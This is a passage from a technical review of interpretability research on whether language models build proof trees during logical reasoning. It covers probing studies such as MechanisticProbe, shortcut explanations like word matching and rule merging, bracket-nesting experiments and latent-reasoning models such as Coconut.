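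The pattern reversed on ARC. The usefulness score was 97.49% at depth 1 and 96.49% at depth 2, but the height scores were only 61.73% and 53.40%. LLaMA answered about 56% of these questions correctly, so attending to the right statements did not guarantee a correct answer.

Hou and colleagues then repeated the analysis, starting with only the lower layers and adding one layer at a time. On ProofWriter, the usefulness score levelled off by layer 2, while the height score kept rising until the middle layers. The probe could identify useful facts by layer 2 and useful rules only later. Hou and colleagues interpret this as LLaMA first finding the useful statements and then reasoning with them. But with 20 statements the usefulness score levelled off at a low value, so the model can't have found them very clearly. Two layers can also do little more than match words, such as "Erin" in both the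 question and a fact.

### Does the model use these patterns?

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can detect information the model never uses, so they removed attention heads from the GPT-2 models trained on the number task. For each head, they measured whether its attention concentrated on numbers of a particular rank, such as the third smallest, or on a particular position in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most sensitive to rank reduced accuracy sharply, whereas removing the 40% most sensitive to position had little effect. For k = 1, the model still did well after losing 90% of the position-sensitive heads.

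The tree in this task depends on rank, not position, so the team argues that the heads behind the probe's scores also produce the answer. This is good evidence that the model needs rank-sensitive heads, but weaker evidence that it follows the tree, because any method of finding the k-th smallest number has to compare sizes. The team didn't prune heads this way in LLaMA.

For LLaMA, they relied on correlations. They drew 2,048 random groups of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems and calculated the few-shot model's accuracy and probe scores in each group. Accuracy correlated with the height score at 0.71 but with the usefulness score at only 0.27. The height score therefore accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy among groups (0.71² ≈ 0.50). But a third factor could affect both accuracy and the height score. For example, problems with fewer statements have higher accuracy and generally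 higher height scores, so a group with many of them would tend to do well on both.

The team also tested robustness by changing one useless statement in each problem from "S" to "That S is false", which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by about 10% where the height score was below 0.7 and rose by about 4% where it was high. They conclude that predictions are more reliable when attention encodes the correct tree. The drop at low scores fits this view, but the rise is odd, because a model that followed the proof would ignore the altered statement and its accuracy would stay the same.

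The researchers argue that the probe finds far more of the tree in trained models than in random ones, that the parts of the tree appear in a sensible order, and that models do better where the tree is clearer. At one point they write that models "indeed reason mechanistically", but in their conclusion they write only that models "may indeed" do so.

### Height can be read from the wording

At depth 1 on ProofWriter, a useful statement's height depends only on whether it is a fact or a rule, because a one-step proof applies one rule (height 1) to one or more facts (height 0). In the Erin example from the appendix of Hou and colleagues, facts have the form "Erin is cold", and rules have forms like "If someone is cold then they are rough". If a model attends differently to conditional sentences than to plain ones, a classifier can determine height from that difference alone, whether or not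 the model ever applied the rule.

The comparison with a random model doesn't rule this out, because it shows what attention reveals without any training, whereas LLaMA had learned from ordinary text how sentences with "if" differ from those without. For problems with two statements, even the random model's attention gave a perfect F1 for height. The formula for the score then divides zero by zero, although the published table lists the score as 100.

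Information about a statement's role, such as "rule" or "conclusion", can also persist through a whole network. Vompa and Tammet marked each token's role in the input of their own models and could read much of this information in every layer. They first corrected for the way each layer rotates the internal representation, because this rotation often makes an ordinary probe trained on one layer fail on the next.

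Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar overlap in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They trained a probe on the activations of Qwen3-14B to tell whether a problem called for deduction, generalising from examples or choosing the best explanation, and it was 100% accurate. After they removed everything they could predict from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, the level of guessing. But each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing the dataset's influence necessarily removed the labels too. The drop therefore shows that reasoning and format cannot be separated using such data, but not that format is the right explanation. The same applies to height and wording in one-step proofs.

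### What the probe leaves out

The ProofWriter results cover only problems with shallow trees. Like the one-rule problems of Hong and colleagues, these problems involve no chaining, so the results cannot be evidence of chaining even if wording has no influence on the height scores. About 70% of ProofWriter problems have a depth of 0 or 1.

Hou and colleagues excluded deeper problems because the annotated tree is not the only valid route, so they could not tell which tree to look for. In the example with Erin, a model could apply the two rules in turn or first merge them into one, a shortcut described earlier. The researchers also removed problems with loops or several annotated proofs, both of which are common in SimpleLogic. Of their language tasks, only ARC at depth 2 involves more than one step, and the height score was lowest there.

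MechanisticProbe keeps only the attention from the question to each premise, so it also omits the attention between premises. It would therefore miss most of what the hand-built BERT does, because that network chains rules perfectly through attention between premises and uses the query only at the end.

One alternative is to follow attention through all the layers and add up how much each token contributes to the answer. Hou and colleagues prove that this fails in deep models where each token sees only earlier ones. If every attention weight is at least ε, the first token's share of the total after L layers is at least

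```
1 − (1 − ε)^L
```

With ε = 0.05 and 32 layers, this is already 81%, regardless of the text. On the number task, the team found similar patterns when they examined attention between all tokens, but they report no such check for LLaMA.

### Later searches

Some later work treats the existence of these trees as established. Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, write that earlier studies "demonstrated" that models implicitly embed reasoning trees, though they add that the mechanism is unclear. Their experiment uses GPT-2 on a word-prediction task with no if-then rules.

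Direct studies of attention have added little since. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) compares attention in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B on a one-step proof. GPT-2, which got the proof wrong, attended strongly to words like "Every" and "is", while Gemma attended more to the words needed next. This comparison covers one example and two very different models, and it provides no evidence about trees. Li and colleagues found tree-like attention in their state-tracking models, but it is not a proof tree either. They suspect it is several overlapping trees, because some links cross or are redundant.

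Most researchers have instead looked for proof structure in activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) studies a model that solves school maths problems without writing unnecessary steps. The paper argues that the model must work out in advance which quantities it needs, and uses probes to test whether the activations encode this and how the quantities depend on each other.

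The closest successor to MechanisticProbe is *LLMs Think with DAGs* by Zhong, He and colleagues (2026). They also used ProofWriter, but with proofs of several steps. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is like a tree except that several later steps can use the same conclusion. In their graphs, every node is a plain statement such as "Fiona is green", and rules appear only as links, which avoids the overlap between height and wording. They gave Qwen3 models the full problem followed by one statement from the proof, but not the proof itself. Linear probes on the activations for that statement predicted its depth in the proof, its distance from other statements and which of them it is directly linked to.

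The probes worked best around layer 25 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers. They did much worse when the model saw the statement without the problem, or when they were given word counts instead of activations. They failed almost completely when the labels were randomly shuffled. The probes could read shallow statements in earlier layers than deep ones, as expected if the model chains rules layer by layer.

Statement depth alone could explain much of the success in recovering individual links. In the test set, 90% of pairs one level apart are directly linked, compared with 8% to 11% of pairs two to five levels apart. By these counts, a probe given only the depth of each statement could link every pair one level apart and reach an F1 of about 0.86. The controls also don't test whether the model merely detects that a statement has already appeared in the problem, which would help separate given facts from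 derived conclusions.

Zhong and colleagues also nudged Qwen3-4B's activations, while it was writing out its reasoning, towards values from which the probes would predict the correct graph. Among 363 attempts at problems that the model had originally got wrong, the number of correct answers rose from 47 without nudging to 63 with one nudge and 73 with three. On problems it had originally got right, accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the graph information the probes detect affects the model's reasoning. But the nudges were based on the correct proof, and the published comparison is with no nudging, not with random changes of the same size.

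*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) did include random changes in a related experiment. The probed models had to find a path through a small tree given in the prompt, so the hierarchy came from the problem rather than from a proof. Probes trained on trees of depth 1 and 2 still predicted distances in trees of depth 3 and 4, but their depth predictions correlated with the true values at only 0.2 to 0.3. On written solutions to school maths problems, removing the activations that the distance probe relied on lowered a reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 2.7 for a random removal of the same size. For a chat model, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points.

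Other interventions suggest that attention matters. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) found in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* that disabling about 3% of attention heads greatly reduced accuracy on ProofWriter when models wrote out their steps.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared what a probe can read from a model with what the model uses. Their two-layer transformers had to close nested brackets in the right order, as in "([{}])". A probe could read the nesting depth from the activations, but removing the information the probe relied on had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4. However, further tests suggested that the depth information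 helps determine where the second layer attends. Hou and colleagues did not run the corresponding test on LLaMA. It would compare the effect of blocking attention from the question to a premise in the proof with the effect of blocking attention to a useless premise.

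## How can a shortcut produce structure that looks like a proof tree?

The premises in a proof tree share words with one another and with the query, and some are facts while others are rules. A model can respond to these properties without deriving one conclusion from another, and a probe may then find the tree anyway. This could happen in at least three ways:

- The model follows matching words from the query to rules and on to facts, but never checks that all the conditions of a rule hold.
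- The model merges rules in parallel, and its partial results cover the same premises as branches of the tree.
- The labels that the probe has to predict coincide with something on the surface of the text, such as sentence type or position.

We can infer from how word matching works that it can imitate a proof tree, but no experiment has shown a logic model doing this. Experiments show that some models merge steps and that merging can leave tree-like attention, but not that this has misled a probe for proof trees. The overlap between probe labels and surface properties is also well documented, but only inference links it to LLaMA's high scores for height on ProofWriter.

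### Following matching words

Take the earlier premises A, B, "if A then C", "if B and C then D" and "if B and G then E". Suppose a model answers queries like this:

1. If the query is a fact, answer "true". Otherwise, find every rule that concludes it.
2. Look up each condition of those rules. If a condition is the conclusion of another rule, look up that rule's conditions too, and so on.
3. Answer "true" if any condition found along the way is a fact, and "false" if none is.

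For the query D, the search finds "if B and C then D". It then finds the fact B, the rule "if A then C" and the fact A. These are the four premises in the proof tree of D, connected in the same way, and the answer "true" is correct. For the query E, the search finds "if B and G then E" and the fact B. Nothing matches G, but finding one fact is enough for the model to answer "true", even though E has no proof.

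This search visits the same premises as backward chaining. Only the last step is different:

```
backward chaining:  D holds if B holds and C holds
word matching:      D holds if B holds or C holds
```

In a transformer like the hand-built BERT, attention looks up the conditions and the feed-forward part checks whether enough of them hold. A network whose feed-forward part requires fewer conditions to hold could therefore have much the same attention links as one that chains rules. A probe that reads only attention would be unlikely to tell them apart.

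Rule-chaining requires all of a rule's conditions to hold, while word matching requires only one, so the two always agree when every rule has a single condition. The trees of Brinkmann and colleagues therefore can't distinguish them. With longer rules, word matching accepts some false queries but never rejects a provable one, because every proof ends in facts and a search that starts from a provable query always reaches a fact. The number of errors depends on how often the generator produces false queries with a partly satisfied rule.

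Two earlier results suggest that word matching was not the main procedure in these models. The LP-trained WP-BART almost never accepted a false query from RP, but it missed most of the deep true ones. The models of Clark and colleagues changed their answer in 81% of cases when a critical premise was removed. In the example with D, a model that relied on word matching would change its answer after only one of the four possible deletions, that of the rule for D. Word matching could still explain some of the remaining 19%, but so could other shortcuts.

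The nearest direct evidence comes from arithmetic. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, tested four language models of the time on problems such as this one:

- Peggy has 5 apples.
- Walter has 2 more apples than Peggy.
- Judy's mother has 3 fewer apples than Peggy.
- Judy has 2 more apples than Walter.
- How many apples does Judy have?

The models had to write out only the steps they needed. The premise about Judy's mother is useless, but it shares a name with the question. The table shows the percentage of problems in which each model used a useless premise of this kind, compared with a random useless premise. GSM8K is a collection of school maths problems. The artificial problems need four steps.

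| Model | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, shared name | Artificial, random | Artificial, shared name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 18.4 | 57.9 | 10.3 | 42.3 |
| Llama 2 | 43.2 | 69.7 | 32.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 67.1 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | 21.1 | 35.5 | 0.0 | 0.01 |

A shared name misled all four models on GSM8K, but only two on the artificial problems. In a second experiment, which used artificial problems with five steps, the team gave each model the correct steps so far and a choice between the right next premise and a useless one that continued from the same person. The further a model was from the answer, the more often it chose the useless premise, most clearly for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues infer that the models can look ahead only a few steps and rely on cues like shared names when the answer is further away.

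This supports the idea that matching words influence which premises a model selects. It doesn't show that a model accepts a rule with a missing condition. The team examined only the models' written output, not their attention.

A more direct test could borrow a measure from *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022), which studies models that compare pairs of texts:

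```
reliance on a heuristic = accuracy where the heuristic is right
                          − accuracy where the heuristic is wrong
```

Comparing E with G is a better test for word matching than comparing D with E. In the five premises, word matching is right about D and wrong about E, but D is true and E is false, so a model that simply preferred "true" would also seem to match words. E and G are both false, and word matching gets G right because no rule concludes it. A model that chains rules should do equally well on queries like E and queries like G, while one that matches words should fail only on those like E.

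### Merging steps

Suppose P is a fact and the rules are "if P then Q", "if Q then R" and "if R then S". Forward chaining proves Q, R and S in three rounds. A network that merges neighbouring premises, as described earlier for sequences of symbols, needs only two:

```
start      P     if P then Q     if Q then R     if R then S
round 1    Q                     if Q then S
round 2    S
```

The result Q in round 1 combines the fact P and the rule "if P then Q", which together form a complete branch of the proof tree. The merged rule "if Q then S" combines the other two premises. Two premises can merge only if the conclusion of one is a condition of the other, so the first round connects only premises that are neighbours in the tree. A probe that tests which premises are relevant and which belong together could recover the tree very well.

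The merged proof is logically valid, so the probe would correctly identify which premises support the answer. But the model never derives R, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model derived Q, then R, then S.

The layers at which Q, R and S become readable can show whether a model chains rules or merges them. If it chains them, Q, R and S should become readable in successive layers. If it merges them as above, S should become readable one layer after Q, and R should not become readable at all. This test works only on proofs of more than one step, because a one-step proof contains no rules to merge. Hou and colleagues left out deeper ProofWriter problems, which removed every problem on which merging and chaining differ.

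### Labels that match the wording

In the one-step ProofWriter proofs discussed earlier, a useful statement's height depends only on whether it is a fact or a rule. A model that answers by counting rules also needs this distinction. If its attention treats rules and facts differently, MechanisticProbe could get a high height score from a model that never applies a rule, although this is an inference.

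Position can cause the same problem. If a dataset always lists premises in the order a proof uses them, a probe can infer each premise's height from its place in the text. Hou and colleagues avoided this in their number task by drawing the lists at random, so that a number's size is independent of its position. Even so, before GPT-2 had trained on the task, when it never gave a correct answer, layer 11 often attended slightly more to the largest number. Part of the structure a probe detects can therefore come from general training on text.

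Longer proofs can separate height from sentence type. In the tree of D, "if B and C then D" and "if A then C" are both rules, but they are at different heights. A probe that can tell their heights apart must use something other than the word "if". But it could still be detecting traces of word matching, because a search along matching words reaches the two rules in the same order as a search through the tree.

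### Correct answers with almost any attention pattern

Nested brackets also form a tree, and researchers have often used them to test transformers. In a string like "([{}])", each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, so we would expect it to attend to that bracket. Researchers call this attention pattern stack-like, because a program would keep the open brackets on a stack and look only at the top one.

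In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings with two types of brackets, nested up to four deep. Every model predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not have stack-like attention patterns. The team measured how much two models' patterns differed by summing the squared differences between their attention weights. Across 40 random starting points, the average was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it. Random attention patterns gave 2.85, so models that solved the same task had attention patterns almost as different as random ones.

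The paper also proves what a solution needs under simplifying assumptions. If the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and nesting depth, the second layer has to satisfy a balance condition:

```
contribution of an opening bracket
+ contribution of its matching closing bracket = 0
```

A matched pair of brackets should have no effect on what comes next, so the contributions of the two brackets must cancel. Otherwise, adding more matched pairs would eventually drown out the information about the bracket that is still open. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that gives equal weight to every earlier symbol. Models restricted to equal weights reached more than 99% accuracy. A model may therefore still use the tree even if its attention patterns don't show one.

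The models had not learned a perfect procedure, however, and their accuracy was much lower on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times as long as those in training. Models that came closer to satisfying the balance condition did better on these strings, and adding a penalty for imbalance during training improved accuracy further. The best indicator of success on long strings was therefore how the parts of the network worked together, which the attention pattern alone does not show.

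Wen and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which attention patterns are easy to interpret but misleading. They trained a four-layer model to copy bracket strings, which it did with over 96% accuracy. A model can copy a string without using attention, because each token already carries its own identity from layer to layer. Yet one layer attended mainly to closing brackets, a pattern that looks meaningful. In another copying model, some heads attended to the current token, which fits the task, while others again attended more to closing brackets.

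Attention can still be useful evidence. In the bracket models of Sharma and colleagues, blocking the link to the matching bracket almost eliminated correct answers. This intervention was informative because it tested whether the model needed the link.

### A pattern that predicts the rule without implementing it

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets. Half the training strings were properly nested, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts.

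All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The team then tested them on 1,000 strings like "())(()", which has three opening and three closing brackets but is not properly nested. A model that only counts brackets accepts such strings, while one that checks nesting rejects them. Sixty-six models accepted every string, and 28 rejected at least 90%. The others fell in between, including 18 one-layer models that judged these strings by their first symbol alone.

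The researchers looked for attention heads that track violations of nesting. A violation is a position where more brackets have closed than opened, such as the third symbol in "())(()". They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the relevant training-type strings. Among the two- and three-layer models with a hierarchical head, 96% rejected most of the strings that were not nested. Of all the models that rejected most of those strings, 68% had a hierarchical head.

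The number of layers and the strength of weight decay also predicted which rule a model learned. But on models with combinations of these settings that were absent from the predictors' training data, the settings predicted no better than chance, while a predictor based on the heads still ranked a nesting model above a non-nesting one 73% of the time.

The researchers made all attention uniform to test whether the heads implement the nesting rule. This weakened the rule in models with one type of hierarchical head, which always attends to violations. It strengthened the rule in models with the other type, which changes what it attends to depending on how the string ends, so heads of this second type accompanied the nesting rule but interfered with it.

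This last result depends on sorting the heads by their attention on the unfamiliar strings. When the researchers sorted them by their attention on familiar strings, removing the pattern tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The two methods group the heads differently because about a quarter of the heads that switch their preference on familiar strings behaved differently on unfamiliar ones.

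The team found a simpler mismatch in 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct question begins with "does", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, but a model that moves the first auxiliary begins with "doesn't". Models with a head that attends to the main auxiliary were more likely to follow the correct rule, and 76% of the 59 models with such a head mostly did. But disabling these heads changed accuracy on the test sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

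Li, Kaufmann and colleagues describe the case of heads that work against the rule as an existence proof, not a general result. The models that counted brackets rarely had hierarchical heads, so the case is also not an example of a shortcut that imitates a hierarchy. For proof trees, the study suggests that a tree-like pattern may be a good sign that a model follows the structure of a proof, even if the pattern isn't part of the mechanism. But the pattern can't show how the model reaches the answer, and if removing it has no effect, that doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut.

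### Search patterns in latent reasoning models

Some newer models do part of their reasoning in internal steps that can't be read as text. After processing the problem, such a model feeds its final-layer activations back in as the next input several times before it answers. Researchers call these inputs latent thoughts. Coconut, the best-known training method, starts with written reasoning steps and gradually replaces them with latent thoughts.

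The Coconut paper tests its method on ProsQA, a set of puzzles with one-condition rules about invented words. In one example, Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The model must decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple.

The developers reported that early latent thoughts represented several possible next steps at once, while later ones concentrated on steps leading to the answer. They interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. When each rule has only one condition, searching this way from Rex amounts to forward chaining.

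Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested this interpretation with GPT-2 models in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. Their main control had the same format and training schedule as Coconut but used fixed learned tokens in place of the numbers fed back, and it showed the same search-like pattern. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the training stages showed the reverse pattern. The pattern therefore depended on the training schedule and did not require the feedback that was supposed to carry out the search.

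The team also tested the models with the latent thoughts removed. The table gives percent accuracy. CODI, another training method, compresses written reasoning into latent thoughts.

| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | ProsQA, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
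| Control without feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On ProsQA, Coconut did just as well without its latent thoughts, the steps in which the search seemed to take place. When the model was running on a different problem, patching in its activations for the original problem's text largely brought back the original answer, but patching in the original latent thoughts had no effect. On arithmetic, the latent thoughts clearly mattered in both tests.

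Even on ProsQA, the latent thoughts had some influence on the answer. The researchers identified the directions in the thoughts to which the answer was most sensitive. Greatly amplifying these directions changed far more answers than amplifying random ones did, both in Coconut and in the control without feedback. Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts can influence the answer to different degrees, and that a model may have other ways to find the answer when it loses them.

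In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) got a different result from the same kind of model by translating the latent thoughts of a GPT-2 Coconut model into words. The final answer dominated throughout. In a model trained to write out its steps, the correct next word dominated until the last step, when the answer took over. Their Coconut model scored 99.0% on ProsQA with or without latent thoughts, and three other pretrained models lost at most 1.0 point without them. They describe this as a shortcut in which the model finds the answer while reading the question and then copies it through the latent thoughts.

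However, a model that bypasses the latent thoughts with this shortcut may still use the rules. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so before the first latent thought it may already chain or merge the few rules that ProsQA requires. Neither study establishes how the model finds the answer.

Models trained from scratch behaved differently. On a simplified version of ProsQA, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with latent thoughts but only 13.8% without them, and its thoughts did represent both the correct next step and alternatives. Having few layers can't fully explain the gap, because a 12-layer model trained from scratch also dropped from 91.2% to 34.1% without latent thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches models to commit to a single word in their last layers. A search pattern may therefore reflect a real search in one model but have almost no role in another, even on similar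 problems.

### Tests that separate chaining from shortcuts

The table applies five tests to the premises A, B, "if A then C", "if B and C then D" and "if B and G then E". The predictions follow from the procedures, not from experiments. "Counting rules" represents any statistical shortcut in a model whose apparent proof tree comes only from the wording.

| Test | Rule-chaining | Word matching | Merging rules | Counting rules |
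|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the needed fact A, query D | Changes to "false" | Stays "true" | Changes to "false" | Hardly changes |
| Add "if B and H then G", where H is unprovable, query G | Stays "false" | Changes to "true" | Stays "false" | Leans slightly more towards "true" |
| Change the generator | Same accuracy at familiar depths | Errors on false queries become more or less common | Same accuracy if the method is exact | Accuracy changes, with errors on true and false queries |
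| Use proofs with more steps than the model has layers | Misses true queries | Often still "true", because one nearby fact is enough | Can succeed, especially with one-condition rules | No particular limit |
| Change C from proved to unproved inside the network, query D | Changes to "false" | Stays "true" | No separate value for C to change | No effect |

Researchers can easily test a model by removing a fact or adding a rule, because both tests require only new problems. Together, the tests can expose word matching and counting, but a model that merges rules correctly passes both. To distinguish merging from chaining, researchers need either longer proofs or access to the network's internal values.

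Changing the generator works best when the experimenter knows which cue to change. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) trained Coconut on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several texts, and planted cues in the texts. The model was almost 100% accurate when the cues pointed to the right answer. Accuracy fell to 13% without the cues and to nearly 0% when they pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without planted cues stayed slightly above 60% in all three cases.

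The paper attributes this reliance to the latent thoughts because the share of errors caused by the cues rose from 20% to nearly 100% when latent thoughts were added to training. But that was also the model's second pass through the data, which gave it more time to learn the cue. The comparison of the three test sets is strong evidence that the model used a shortcut, but the timing is weaker evidence that latent thoughts caused it to do so.

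Results on paths longer than the layer limit can also be ambiguous, because a model can succeed on them by switching methods. The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues chains rules for the first few steps and then combines stored paths with an informed guess, so it did not suddenly fail when a path was longer than it could climb.

Changing an internal value is the most direct test of chaining, but it requires knowing where the network stores "C is proved". A positive result is more convincing than a negative one. Suppose someone removes the fact A, then marks C as proved inside the network. If the answer to D returns to "true", the model evidently uses C. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have another copy of the information. In the bracket models of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, making all attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average but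 had large effects on unfamiliar ones, so interventions should also be tested on problems from another generator.

Interventions on a model's internal states also need a comparison with random changes of the same size, because a large enough change can alter an answer without revealing anything about how the model normally works. When Aswal and colleagues amplified parts of the latent thoughts in arithmetic problems, amplifying random directions changed about as many answers as amplifying the directions they had identified as important.

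No study appears to have looked for proof trees inside a model that demonstrably relies on SimpleLogic's statistical features, such as the numbers of rules and facts or the branching factor. Doing so would be the most direct way to test whether a statistical shortcut can produce a convincing tree. The labels already exist, because Enström and colleagues added proof steps to all 840,000 problems in their version of the dataset. Researchers could fit a tree probe to the RP-trained BERT and check whether the probe still finds the trees in deep LP problems, where the model's accuracy is close to chance. A network that gets its answers from a known shortcut would be a much more demanding control than the randomly initialised networks Hou and colleagues used, which have learned neither to reason nor to use a shortcut.
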